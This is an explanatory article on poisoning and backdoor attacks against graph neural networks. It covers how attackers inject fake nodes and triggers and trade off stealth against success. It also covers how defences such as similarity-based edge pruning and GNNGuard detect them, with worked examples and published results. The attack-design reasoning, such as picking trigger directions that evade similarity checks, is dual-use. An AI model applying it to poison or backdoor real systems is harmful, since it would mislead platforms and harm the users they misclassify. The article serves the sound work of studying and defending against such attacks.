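# Feature similarity and stealth in data poisoning: how hiding injected nodes affects attack success

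## What is graph poisoning, and what makes it detectable?

Graph poisoning is an attack in which someone tampers with network data before a machine learning model is trained on it. The network may consist of papers that cite one another, customers who send each other money, or people on a social platform. Attackers often cannot alter the genuine members, so they add fake ones and link them to the real ones. The fakes must change the model's predictions without being caught by any checks the data owner runs. These goals conflict because the most effective fakes tend to look unlike the genuine members around them.

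*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social platform that trains a model to find malicious users and takes many of its labels from user reports. An attacker can open fake accounts, link them to real users and file false reports. Suppose the attacker wants the platform to suspend particular real people, such as commercial rivals.

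Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, when fake accounts made up an estimated 5% of daily active people. Most of these accounts may have nothing to do with poisoning, since Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also counts personal profiles that people open for a business or a pet. But *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, cites graph neural networks, which are vulnerable to poisoning, as a way to find fake accounts, social bots and malicious users.

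### Nodes, edges and message passing

A social network can be represented as a graph in which each account is a node and each friendship is an edge. Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe the account, such as links posted per day and replies to friends per day. A real user with features (1, 3) posts one link and writes three replies a day.

A graph neural network (GNN) predicts from a node's features combined with those of its neighbours. It combines them by message passing, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, write as

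$$H_u^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W_k \cdot \rho\left(\{H_v^{(k-1)} : v \in \mathcal{N}(u) \cup \{u\}\}\right)\right)$$

Here $H_u^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $u$ after round $k$, and $H_u^{(0)}$ is its features. The function $\rho$ averages or sums over the node and its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(u)$. The matrix $W_k$ holds weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function.

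Without $W_k$ and $\sigma$, each round averages a node's features with those of its neighbors. If a user at (1, 3) has two friends at (2, 4) and (0, 2), one round gives (1, 3) again. If an attacker links a fake account with features (9, 1) to the user, the average over the four nodes becomes (3, 2.5). The user then looks like someone who posts three links a day, although their own features haven't changed. After a second round, accounts two edges away also affect the result.

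### Poisoning, backdoors and test-time injection

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) sorts tampering into changed features, added or deleted edges, and injected nodes. Only one of the fourteen representative attacks in its table injected nodes. Injection has since drawn more attention because an attacker seldom controls other people's accounts.

The timing of the tampering matters as much as its form. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as control over a subset of the training data. A backdoor attack is a special case of poisoning that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a certain pattern, the trigger, is present and behave normally otherwise. It is the only attack in the taxonomy that needs control of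 both training and test data. Test-time injection misleads an already trained model without changing its training data.

| Threat | Control over training | Control at test time | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning without a trigger | Part of the graph, sometimes labels | None needed | Errors in general, or on chosen nodes |
| Backdoor | Injected nodes and, usually, the labels of the nodes they attach to | Injected nodes again | One chosen label wherever the trigger appears |
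| Test-time injection | None | Injected nodes, their features and edges | Errors by a model already trained |

Test-time attackers also work within limits. The attackers Chen and colleagues study cannot see the model. They can add only a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of edges, and must keep every feature value between the smallest and largest values in the real data.

Papers often compare these threats directly, and such results need careful reading. On OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, Dai and colleagues compared their backdoor attack, UGBA, with two test-time injection attacks. Against RobustGCN, a model designed to resist tampering, UGBA succeeded on 95.4% of its targets and the other two on about 74%. But the backdoor attacker had also planted 160 false labels before training, so the gap reflects both a better design and a more powerful attacker. Defences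 against one threat also don't automatically work against another. According to *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), most GNN defences with a mathematical guarantee cover only test-time attacks.

### A backdoor from start to finish

The attacker first chooses target nodes, the genuine nodes that will receive triggers. Early attacks picked them at random. UGBA clusters the nodes and looks for representative ones, favouring those with fewer edges because a false label on a well-connected node also affects its neighbours and visibly damages the model.

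The attacker next creates the trigger, usually a few injected nodes. In UGBA, a small neural network reads the target node's features and generates the trigger nodes' features and the edges among them. The attacker can see the training graph but not the platform's model, so they develop the attack on a substitute model. Triggers also vary in how they connect to their targets. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that one attack, DPGBA, learned to connect a three-node trigger to its target with one edge on Cora, a small citation network, and with three edges on OGB-arxiv.

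The attacker then gives the target nodes the target label. In the running example, the attacker reports the chosen users so that the platform records them as malicious. Clean-label attacks skip this step and choose target nodes that already belong to the target class.

Now the platform trains. In the notation of Dai and colleagues, it finds the parameters

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(G_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(a(G_i, g_i)), y_t\big)$$

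The left-hand sum runs over the honestly labelled nodes $V_L$. $G_i$ is the part of the graph that the prediction for node $i$ depends on, $y_i$ is the node's true label, and $\ell$ is a penalty for error. The right-hand sum runs over the target nodes $V_P$, where $a(G_i, g_i)$ is $G_i$ with trigger $g_i$ attached and $y_t$ is the target label. The platform minimises both sums together without knowing that the second exists. The easiest way for the model to keep both low is to learn that this kind of neighbour means "malicious".

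Months later, the attacker picks a user who joined after the model was trained and links a new trigger to that account. The model then flags the user. This requires no new optimisation, and Dai and colleagues report that attacking each new node takes 0.0017 seconds.

### Attack success and clean accuracy

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. Yang and colleagues leave out nodes that belonged to the target class anyway:

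$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered nodes from other classes that the model assigns to the target class}}{\text{all triggered nodes from other classes}}$$

Suppose the attacker attaches triggers to 100 accounts, 20 of which really are malicious, and the trigger does nothing. For an accurate model, ASR is zero with the exclusion and 20% without it. A similar effect probably explains why several defeated attacks still score 21 to 22% in Dai and colleagues' results on Pubmed, another citation network. Their target label was class 0, which contains 20.8% of Pubmed's nodes by Yang and colleagues' count.

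Clean accuracy is the share of untouched nodes that the model classifies correctly. To measure both quantities, Dai and colleagues held back 20% of each graph, attached triggers to half of those nodes and left the other half unchanged. Clean accuracy should be compared with that of a model trained on an unpoisoned graph, because this baseline varies between graphs. It is about 83% on Cora and only 46% on Flickr, a graph of images that share properties.

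### Measuring similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature vectors:

$$\text{sim}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

For the user at (1, 3) and the friend at (2, 4), the numerator is 1×2 + 3×4 = 14 and the denominator is √10 × √20 ≈ 14.14, so their similarity is 0.99. The similarity between the same user and the fake account at (9, 1) is 0.42. Vector length doesn't affect the score, so an account at (10, 30), ten times as active as the user in both respects, scores the maximum of 1.

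Feature homophily applies the same measure to a whole neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues define it for node $u$ as

$$h_u = \text{sim}\Big(X_u, \; \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{X_v}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\Big)$$

where $X_u$ holds the features of $u$ and $d_u$ is its number of edges. If all the neighbours in the example have equally many edges, the user's homophily is 1.00 before the attack and 0.78 after it. In practice the fake account may pull harder than that. An account with a single edge enters the sum with ten times the weight of a friend who has a hundred.

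Whether a node's homophily is low depends on the graph. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured an average homophily for clean nodes of 0.18 on Cora, 0.26 on Pubmed, 0.32 on Flickr and 0.83 on OGB-arxiv. A node at 0.2 is therefore close to average on Cora but far below average on OGB-arxiv. Much of the evidence on graph backdoors comes from these four graphs. None is a friendship network, so their figures apply to the fake-account case only by analogy.

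### Five ways an attack can show

Poisoning many nodes can make an attack easier to detect. Dai and colleagues tested GTA, an earlier attack that designs a trigger for each target node without regard to stealth, on OGB-arxiv. Its ASR was 37.4% with 80 poisoned nodes and 94.8% with 2,400. Papers define "poisoned node" differently. Dai and colleagues mean a target node with a false label, so their budget of 160, at three nodes per trigger, allows 480 injected trigger nodes. Yang and colleagues also count the trigger nodes. The poisoned share also depends on whether the defender examines nodes or labels. The 480 trigger nodes are well under 1% of the OGB-arxiv training graph, but the 160 false labels are roughly 1% of the labels used for training.

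Edges between dissimilar nodes are another sign of poisoning, and the one that cosine similarity detects directly. Defenders can remove these edges (edge pruning), which defeats several of the older attacks.

A node's features may also be unusual in themselves, whatever it connects to. Either sign can appear without the other. A friendship between a bank's account and a teenager's is odd even if both accounts are ordinary, while a fake account linked to an eccentric user may closely match that user and resemble nobody else on the platform. An attack can also disturb features without injecting nodes. SPEAR, which Pan and colleagues tested, hides its trigger in the features of the target nodes and leaves every edge in place. On OGB-arxiv it lowered the homophily of those nodes to 0.09, compared with 0.81 for clean nodes.

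Wrong labels expose an attack to anyone who can check them. For example, a moderator who reads a reported user's posts may see that the report is false. The check is harder on many graphs because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a person can seldom tell a node's true label from its features and edges. Clean-label attacks contain no wrong labels, so checking labels does not reveal them.

Finally, poisoning may make the model less accurate on its ordinary task. With GTA on Cora, Yang and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall from 83.6% to 75.9%, a drop that most operators would investigate. Dai and colleagues, also with ten target nodes and three-node triggers, saw it fall only from 83.1% to 82.9%. The loss evidently depends on how the experimenters tune the attack and train the model. A platform can notice the loss only if it knows what accuracy to expect.

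### Stealth cost

An attacker can try to suppress any of these signs by accepting a constraint. UGBA, for instance, aims to keep every edge it creates above a similarity threshold, the lowest cosine similarity the attacker allows. Stealth cost is the attack success lost when such a constraint is added and all else is held fixed:

$$\text{stealth cost} = \text{ASR}_{\text{unconstrained}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{constrained}}$$

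A comparison between the constrained and unconstrained attacks must use the same graph, model, number of target nodes, trigger size and defence. Against an undefended model, the unconstrained attack's success rate (ASR) minus the constrained attack's shows how much success the attacker gives up for stealth. With a detector running, this difference can be negative, because the detector may stop the unconstrained attack and miss the constrained one. The attacker may also need to poison more nodes to reach the same ASR with the constrained attack.

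Results from Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much attack success falls when an attacker avoids one sign of poisoning, wrong labels. They ran DPGBA on an undefended Cora model with one-node triggers and ten target nodes. ASR was 74.8% in the ordinary version and 53.7% in the clean-label version, 21 percentage points lower. Clean-label attacks with 20, 40 and 80 target nodes also stayed below 74.8%, and only the one with 160 passed it, at 81.2%. Both comparisons are weak evidence, though, because the two versions come from separate experiments and clean-label ASR fell from 70.9% to 61.6% as the number of target nodes rose from 20 to 80.

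## Why do effective injected nodes look unlike their neighbours?

An injected node works by changing the combined features that the model computes for its target. Features that match the neighbourhood barely change that combination, and may even reinforce the prediction the attacker wants to change. An attacker who cares only about success therefore tends to choose features that the neighbourhood lacks. How much these features differ from the neighbourhood's depends on the number of injected nodes, the target, and most of all whether the attacker faces a trained model or can influence its training.

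### A worked example with a fixed model

Suppose the platform's model classifies users as A (ordinary) or B (malicious). Each account has two features, the first counting towards A and the second towards B. A target and its three neighbours all have features (1, 0). The model adds the four vectors to get (4, 0) and classifies the target as B only if the second coordinate exceeds the first, so it classifies the target as A by a margin of 4. Averaging the vectors would give the same result, because it divides both coordinates by the same number.

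The attacker now links $k$ injected nodes to the target. Each has length 1 and lies at an angle $\theta$ to the target, so its features are $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and its cosine similarity to the target is $\cos\theta$. The sum becomes $(4 + k\cos\theta, \; k\sin\theta)$, and B wins when

$$k(\sin\theta - \cos\theta) > 4$$

| Cosine similarity to the target | Gain for B per injected node | Nodes the attacker needs |
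|---|---|---|
| −0.71 (the attacker's best choice) | 1.41 | 3 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 283 |
| 0.71 or higher | Below zero | No number works |

With no constraint, the attacker picks an angle of 135°, which points both away from A and towards B. Tightening a similarity threshold first removes the component pointing away from A, then reduces the component pointing towards B. At 45°, where the cosine is about 0.71, the injected node lies on the model's boundary between the classes. Any node closer to the target falls on A's side, so adding more of them only increases A's lead.

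In this example, as the injected nodes become more similar to their neighbours, the attacker first needs more of them, and then the attack fails outright. An attacker limited to ten nodes succeeds at a similarity of 0.47 and fails at 0.48. On a real graph, the attack success rate would fall gradually because targets differ.

### Length, neighbours and borderline targets

Cosine similarity ignores length, so an attacker can inject a few nodes with long feature vectors instead of many with short ones. For example, one injected node of length 11 at cosine 0.5 has features of about (5.5, 9.53). The sum becomes (9.5, 9.53) and B wins, although a similarity check gives this node the same score as one of length 1 pointing in the same direction. Yang and colleagues describe the same choice for backdoors, where flipping a prediction takes either many trigger nodes or a few very influential ones.

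A limit on feature values narrows this gap. If injected values must stay between −1 and 1, as genuine ones do, the longest possible feature vector at cosine 0.5 is (0.58, 1), and the attacker needs ten such nodes. Even without the limit, extra length doesn't help above a cosine of 0.71, because a longer vector on A's side adds more to A.

The figure of 0.71 is specific to this target, which lies 45° from the boundary. If the target and its neighbours all lay at 40° instead, with features of about (0.77, 0.64), an injected node at 50° would be on B's side and still have a similarity of 0.98 to the target. Five such nodes would be enough. An attacker can therefore attack borderline users discreetly with few nodes. Well-connected users take many more. With 30 neighbours at (1, 0) instead of three, the unconstrained attacker needs 22 nodes, and an attacker held to a similarity of 0.6 needs 156.

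Chen and colleagues derive a condition with the same shape for a single injected node $w$ attached to a target $u$. To change the prediction, the node must satisfy

$$\text{sim}(X_u, X_w) \le -\alpha \sqrt{\frac{d_u}{d_u + 1}} \; (h_u + \beta\gamma)$$

where $d_u$ is the target's number of edges, $h_u$ is its feature homophily, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which a model that sees only the target's own features prefers the correct class. The required similarity falls as any of these three rises. The proof leaves the scaling factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unspecified, so the condition tells a defender which nodes are hard to attack discreetly but doesn't supply a threshold.

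### From editing a graph to injecting nodes

The toy model has one round of message passing and two features. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version by comparing two attackers who face the same trained model. One edits the existing graph, for example by adding an edge between two genuine nodes, and the other injects nodes. Their first theorem is that the injecting attacker can do at least as much harm with an equal or smaller budget.

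The proof turns each edit into an injection. Suppose the editor harms target $u$ by linking it to $v$, a genuine node of another class. The injector adds a new node $w$, links it to both $u$ and $v$, and chooses its features so that the model's output for $u$ comes out the same. For one round of message passing, the choice is

$$X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v + 1}} \; X_v$$

where $d_v$ here counts $v$ itself as well as its neighbours. If $v$ has ten neighbours, $d_v$ is 11 and $w$ gets the features of $v$ halved. The injector has now matched the editor. But the features of $w$ belong to the attacker, who can go on adjusting them, and any adjustment worth making does further harm. The theorem counts one injected node as equal to one altered edge, even though each node in this construction brings two edges with it. It also doesn't consider which is harder to carry out in practice.

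The further adjustments are what give the attacker away. Halving a vector leaves its direction alone, so $w$ starts out exactly as similar to the target as $v$ was. The attacker then improves $w$ by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulls any out-of-range value back within the limits. Chen and colleagues prove that similarity never rises from one step $t$ to the next:

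$$\text{sim}(X_u, X_w)^{(t+1)} \le \text{sim}(X_u, X_w)^{(t)}$$

In the proof, all nodes of a class have identical features. With three classes, a node of class 1 has features (1, −0.5, −0.5) and a node of class 2 has (−0.5, 1, −0.5), so their similarity is −0.50. Suppose the target belongs to class 1 and $w$ starts as a copy of the class 2 node. If the model treats each coordinate as evidence for one class, the attacker gains by lowering the first coordinate and raising the other two. Changing each coordinate by 0.1 moves $w$ to (−0.6, 1.1, −0.4) and lowers its similarity to the target to −0.59, so in this setting, adding evidence against the target's class also moves $w$ further from the target's features.

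A defender can use this by pruning every edge with similarity at or below $s_G$, the lowest similarity on any edge of the clean graph. On a graph with varied features, this removes hardly any genuine edges. The injected edge is never more similar than the edited edge it replaced, so any threshold that removes the edited edge also removes the injected one. The flexibility that made injection stronger therefore also makes it easier to remove, and by the second theorem, injection does no more harm than editing once the defender prunes.

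### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem allows a tie between editing and injection, and its assumptions tend to produce one. When all nodes of a class have identical features, all edges between different classes have the same similarity. If the clean graph contains even one such edge, the pruning rule removes them all, edited and injected alike, and both attacks fail. Editing can do strictly better only when features vary more than the proof allows. The falling-similarity result has a similar weakness in the two-class case, the only one that Chen and colleagues work through in full. The features there are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the injected node's similarity starts at −1 and cannot fall further.

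A larger gap is that the second theorem holds only for attackers who ignore the pruning check. Its proof considers three cases, and in one of them the injected edge stays above the pruning threshold. Chen and colleagues dismiss this case as "unlikely to happen" because the attacker would continue to optimise and push the similarity lower. But an attacker who knows about the check can stop early, and Chen and colleagues later build such an attack by rewarding homophily in the attacker's objective.

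The theory's remaining assumptions limit which models and attacks it covers. It uses a linearised GNN, which drops the non-linear function between rounds, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that methods developed this way transfer poorly to models with normalisation layers. The pruning theorem covers only injections that start from an added edge, using the construction above, and then follow PGD. Another search method might find equally harmful features closer to the target's. The theory also assumes that the model is already trained, so the theorems apply to test-time injection and not to poisoning.

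### Attacks that leave similarity alone

If optimised features cause the drop in similarity, injection without optimisation should cause little or none. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tests an attack that injects real users from other graphs and leaves their features unchanged. Homophily hardly changed, and for most of the models a larger attack budget raised it. No attacked test graph had a lower homophily score than those already found in the training graphs, so a rule that cuts nodes below the training range would have caught nothing. This is not a clean test, however, because the users in that dataset already resembled one another closely, so almost any new edge between them would have looked normal.

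The graph also affects which changes do harm. In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) study attackers who change edges between genuine nodes. They use a two-round linear model and, like Chen and colleagues, features that depend only on a node's class. For homophilous graphs, where neighbours tend to share a class, they prove that a single change can harm a target only if it adds an edge or path to another class or removes one within the same class. Many changes that lower homophily still do no harm. They also prove that changes to the target's own edges do more damage than changes further away, so an attacker who hides the unusual connection behind an ordinary-looking neighbour loses some effect.

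On a heterophilous graph, whose edges often join unlike nodes, the harmful move can be to connect similar nodes rather than dissimilar ones, and such an edge would pass a similarity check. The model learns that neighbours often differ, so a neighbour from the target's own class may count as evidence against that class. By the formula of Zhu and colleagues, this happens on a five-class graph if the target and the node at the other end of the changed edge each have 50 edges and fewer than about 17% of neighbours share a class. If either node has few edges, the attacker must connect dissimilar nodes even on a heterophilous graph.

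### Why backdoors can avoid part of the cost

The analysis so far assumes that the model's decision rule is fixed. In a backdoor attack, the platform trains the model on data that include the attacker's labels, so the attacker can change what the model treats as evidence for B. The ceiling in the worked example therefore no longer applies.

Suppose each account also has a third feature, which is 0 for every genuine user. The target is now (1, 0, 0). The model predicts B when the second coordinate plus a learned weight $w$ times the third exceeds the first. On clean data, $w$ always multiplies zero, so making it large would not improve the model's fit.

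The attacker links one trigger node with features (0.8, 0, 0.6) to the target. The feature vector has length 1 and a similarity of 0.8, and no number of nodes that similar could fool the fixed model. The feature sum is now (4.8, 0, 0.6), so the model predicts B if $0.6w > 4.8$, that is, if $w > 8$. During training, the attacker attached such triggers to several similar targets and had those targets labelled B. A model of this form can fit those labels by raising $w$ above 8, which changes no prediction for a genuine neighbourhood.

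A trigger with a higher similarity $c$ to the target needs a larger weight:

$$w > \frac{4 + c}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

The weight must exceed about 15.9 at a similarity of 0.95 and about 35 at 0.99. The required weight grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1, but is finite for any $c$ below 1. The attacker must now get the platform's training to produce a large enough weight, rather than find features that overcome the neighbours' influence.

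### Will training produce the weight?

Neural networks can fit false labels. When Chen and colleagues replaced all the labels on Cora with random ones, a small GNN with two rounds of message passing still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training nodes. But a backdoor also requires the model to respond to the trigger on nodes it was not trained on.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that an attacker can exploit unused directions in feature space when the target is a linear classifier of ordinary, unconnected examples. If the clean data leave a direction unused, the attacker can add a trigger in that direction to some training examples, give them the target label, and expect a model that fits the training set to misclassify most new examples with the trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the attacker's desired success rate and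 the model's complexity. It does not grow with the clean dataset, so the poisoned share of a large dataset can be tiny. If the model has far more features than the data use, a random direction usually works, so the attacker does not need to know which directions are unused.

In the same paper, Manoj and Blum show that a defender can detect some backdoors by capping the size of the model's weights. This works when the trigger is no larger than the clean data's margin, the gap between the classes and the decision boundary, and the cap is set to match that margin. With enough poisoned examples, no permitted model can fit every training label with the required margin, and the defender can tell from the leftover errors that something is wrong. In the worked example, a cap of 8 on $w$ would have this effect on the trigger at similarity 0.8. Many training methods already penalise large weights,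 so similarity may still hinder a backdoor by requiring a larger weight, such as 15.9 instead of 8.

A direction can be effective for an attack even if clean data use it a little. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the best trigger of a given size points in the direction where clean examples become scarce fastest. If clean data never enter some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar answer for models with about as many features as training examples. It proves, for one common loss function, that the most damaging direction is the one in which clean data vary least, and it reports the same pattern in a deep image classifier with 5% poisoned training data. Neither analysis includes message passing, so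 for graphs they support the example's reasoning but not its numbers.

Flynn and colleagues also found that a more conspicuous training trigger can weaken the attack. They held the trigger's strength at test time constant and varied its strength in training, $\alpha$. The weight that the model learns to place on the trigger direction is approximately

$$\frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants that depend on the data and the training set-up. This rises at first, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then declines.

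In the example, if the training trigger were (0.8, 0, 6) instead of (0.8, 0, 0.6), a weight just above 0.8 would satisfy the attacker's false labels. Training would do little to increase the weight further, so a test-time trigger of 0.6 would contribute only about 0.5 of the 4.8 needed for B. An attacker who can also use the strong trigger at test time avoids this problem, but one who must be discreet at test time does better with a moderate trigger in both training and testing.

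### The unused feature is conspicuous too

The third coordinate works as a trigger only because genuine accounts have negligible values there. If they had values of 0.15, a target and three neighbours would together contribute 0.6, and a weight above 8 would turn that into more than 4.8, enough to overcome A's lead of 4. The model would call ordinary users malicious, and the platform would notice the fall in clean accuracy. A good trigger direction is therefore one in which genuine accounts rarely have noticeable values. The trigger node's similarity of 0.8 to its target is high enough to pass a comparison, but no genuine account has a value like its 0.6 in the third coordinate, so a detector of unusual features could find it without examining any edges.

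Measurements on real backdoors fit this account. Pan and colleagues calculated the average feature homophily of trigger nodes for three attacks:

| Nodes | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean nodes | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| GTA triggers | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| DPGBA triggers | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| UGBA triggers | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

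GTA does not optimise for stealth, and its triggers have slightly negative feature similarity to their neighbours on every graph. DPGBA is designed to make triggers resemble the dataset as a whole, but they are still a poor match for the nodes the attacker attaches them to. UGBA explicitly rewards similarity to the target node, and its triggers come close to the average similarity in the clean graph. Pan and colleagues attribute the small remaining gap to the trigger's internal edges. A trigger node's neighbours include other trigger nodes, and constraining its similarity to the target doesn't control its similarity to them.

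Pan and colleagues also offer a theorem that every effective backdoor leaves its target nodes with lower average homophily than clean nodes. For injected triggers, however, the proof assumes that attaching the trigger reduces the target's similarity to its neighbourhood, which is most of what they set out to prove. Their measurements are better evidence. Target nodes had lower average homophily than clean nodes for all four attacks they tested on all four graphs, and on OGB-arxiv UGBA's targets averaged 0.71 against 0.83. Part of this gap may predate the attack, because they compared the targets with other nodes rather than with the same nodes before the attack, and UGBA deliberately selects its targets.

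## How well do similarity checks find injected nodes?

Similarity checks stop most attacks that aren't designed to evade them, as long as genuine neighbours tend to have similar features. On OGB-arxiv, removing the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes cut the success rate of the GTA backdoor from 94.8% to 1.4%. On some graphs where genuine edges often join dissimilar nodes, comparing features is no better than guessing. Even where removing edges stops the attack, most of the removed edges are genuine.

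### Pruning edges and discarding labels

Pruning grew out of an experiment by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. They trained a GNN with adjustable edge weights on an attacked graph and examined the edges of one target node. The model had learned low weights for most edges to nodes that shared few features with the target, and the attacker had added every edge with a similarity of zero. They concluded that a defender could skip the learned weights and inspect the edges once before training. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of features two nodes share divided by the number that at least one of them has.

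Dai and colleagues use cosine similarity instead. The defender computes the similarity between the two nodes each edge connects, removes the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity and trains on the rest. The defender can also apply the cut-off to edges that appear after training, including those of new triggers.

In the running example, the user has a similarity of 0.42 to the fake account and at least 0.95 to each friend. Cutting edges with similarity below 0.5 therefore removes only the fake account's edge, and the neighbourhood average returns to (1, 3).

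After pruning, the platform's records still list the user as malicious, so the model now trains on an ordinary-looking user with the wrong label. Dai and colleagues therefore test a second defence, which also discards the labels of both nodes joined by each removed edge. This can remove many correct labels. If the removed edges were scattered at random, a node with ten edges would have a 65% chance of losing its label.

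### The pruning test on OGB-arxiv

Dai and colleagues tested both defences against GTA and against two attacks that don't optimise the trigger's features. They used 2,400 poisoned nodes and averaged the results over five runs of GraphSAGE, a common GNN. SBA-Samp copies features from random genuine nodes, and SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of genuine features.

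| Defence | ASR, SBA-Samp | ASR, SBA-Gen | ASR, GTA | Clean accuracy under GTA | Clean accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 70.8% | 94.8% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| Pruning | 8.9% | 31.2% | 1.4% | 64.5% | 62.2% |
| Pruning and discarding labels | 3.2% | 15.3% | 0.04% | 64.1% | 62.6% |

The attack that was strongest without a defence was the easiest to stop, which is expected if optimising features for damage makes them less similar to the target's. The exact drops for the two SBA attacks are uncertain because the same paper gives different undefended success rates elsewhere, 75.5% and 85.9%, at the same budget. That budget was very large, at roughly one false label for every seven genuine ones.

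With GTA present, pruning lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points, or 1.5 with label discarding. On an unattacked graph, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. This gap probably reflects a difference in procedure rather than the removal of malicious edges, because a similar gap appears in another experiment with only 160 poisoned nodes, where the triggers supplied fewer than 1,000 of roughly 75,000 removed edges. A defender who doesn't know whether the graph is poisoned should plan for the larger drop.

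By the same calculation, at least 98% of the edges removed in the smaller experiment were genuine. A defender can therefore disable a backdoor by pruning without learning which nodes are fake, or whether there was an attack.

Pruning also worked on the other three graphs. Averaged over three GNN designs, it cut GTA's success from 90.3% to 17.6% on Cora, from 86.6% to 28.1% on Pubmed and from 88.6% to zero on Flickr. Discarding labels brought the Pubmed figure down to 22.0%, about what a useless trigger would score. On Cora it didn't reduce GTA's success further, and it lowered clean accuracy by another three points.

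### Choosing a threshold

Dai and colleagues choose a similarity threshold based on the share of edges they are willing to remove. Removing about 10% gives a threshold of about 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on Pubmed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv.

The thresholds differ mainly because the two datasets use different kinds of features. Cora records which words from a fixed dictionary appear in each paper. If two papers each contain 20 of these words and share two, their similarity is 2/20, or 0.1, so even related papers can score low. OGB-arxiv describes each paper with 128 continuous numbers, and these vectors point in broadly similar directions. When two vectors share a large component, such as (10, 1) and (10, −1), their similarity is 0.98 even though their second components are opposite. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore remove most of Cora's edges, and a threshold of 0.1 would keep edges that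 are highly unusual for OGB-arxiv.

The similarity gap between malicious and genuine edges also varies by graph. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) repeated the pruning test with newer attacks, including DPGBA. After pruning, DPGBA's success rate was 93.8% on Cora but 21.3% on OGB-arxiv. Pan and colleagues report that the average homophily of DPGBA's triggers is just under 0.1 on both graphs, which is close to the pruning threshold on Cora and far below it on OGB-arxiv.

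The Flickr results fit this explanation less well. DPGBA's triggers had an average homophily of −0.10 there, yet the attack kept a 65.0% success rate after pruning. The standard deviation over three runs was 45.2 points, which is consistent with pruning failing in two runs (success near 97%) and working in one (near 1%). UGBA, an attack built to pass pruning, kept a success rate of at least 93% on all four graphs.

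### Reweighting edges with GNNGuard

Instead of removing a fixed share of edges, a defender can reduce the influence of suspicious neighbours. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, do this in every round of message passing. Their defence has three main operations:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the current representations of the two nodes on each edge. The published code sets any similarity below 0.1 to zero, which removes the edge for that round.
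2. Rescale the remaining similarities into weights, so that similar neighbours count for more.
3. Blend the new weights with those from the previous round, so that the defence doesn't change abruptly between rounds.

The blending rule is

$$\Omega^{(l)} = m\,\Omega^{(l-1)} + (1-m)\,\hat{\Gamma}^{(l)}$$

where $\hat{\Gamma}^{(l)}$ holds the new weights for round $l$, $\Omega^{(l-1)}$ holds the previous ones, and training chooses $m$ between 0 and 1. If the rescaling were simply proportional, the fake account in the running example would supply 18% of the neighbours' combined weight instead of a third. Its influence would shrink but not disappear.

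Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found that GNNGuard's published code differs from its formal description in several ways, such as disabling a learned pruning step. Results reported for GNNGuard may therefore come from slightly different defences, depending on which version the experimenters followed.

Against GTA, Feng and colleagues found reweighting much weaker than pruning:

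| Defence | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| GNNGuard | 98.8% | 60.0% | 58.7% | 40.5% |
| Pruning | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 8.6% |

GNNGuard also reduced clean accuracy on Cora from 89.1% to 79.3%, while pruning left it at 88.8%. These results are not fully independent of the original pruning test because Enyan Dai co-wrote both papers.

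A likely reason for GNNGuard's weakness is that it compares raw features only in the first round. Later rounds compare representations the model has learned, partly from the attacker's false labels. Many GNNs also set negative values in these representations to zero. The cosine between two such vectors can't be negative, so fewer edges fall below 0.1.

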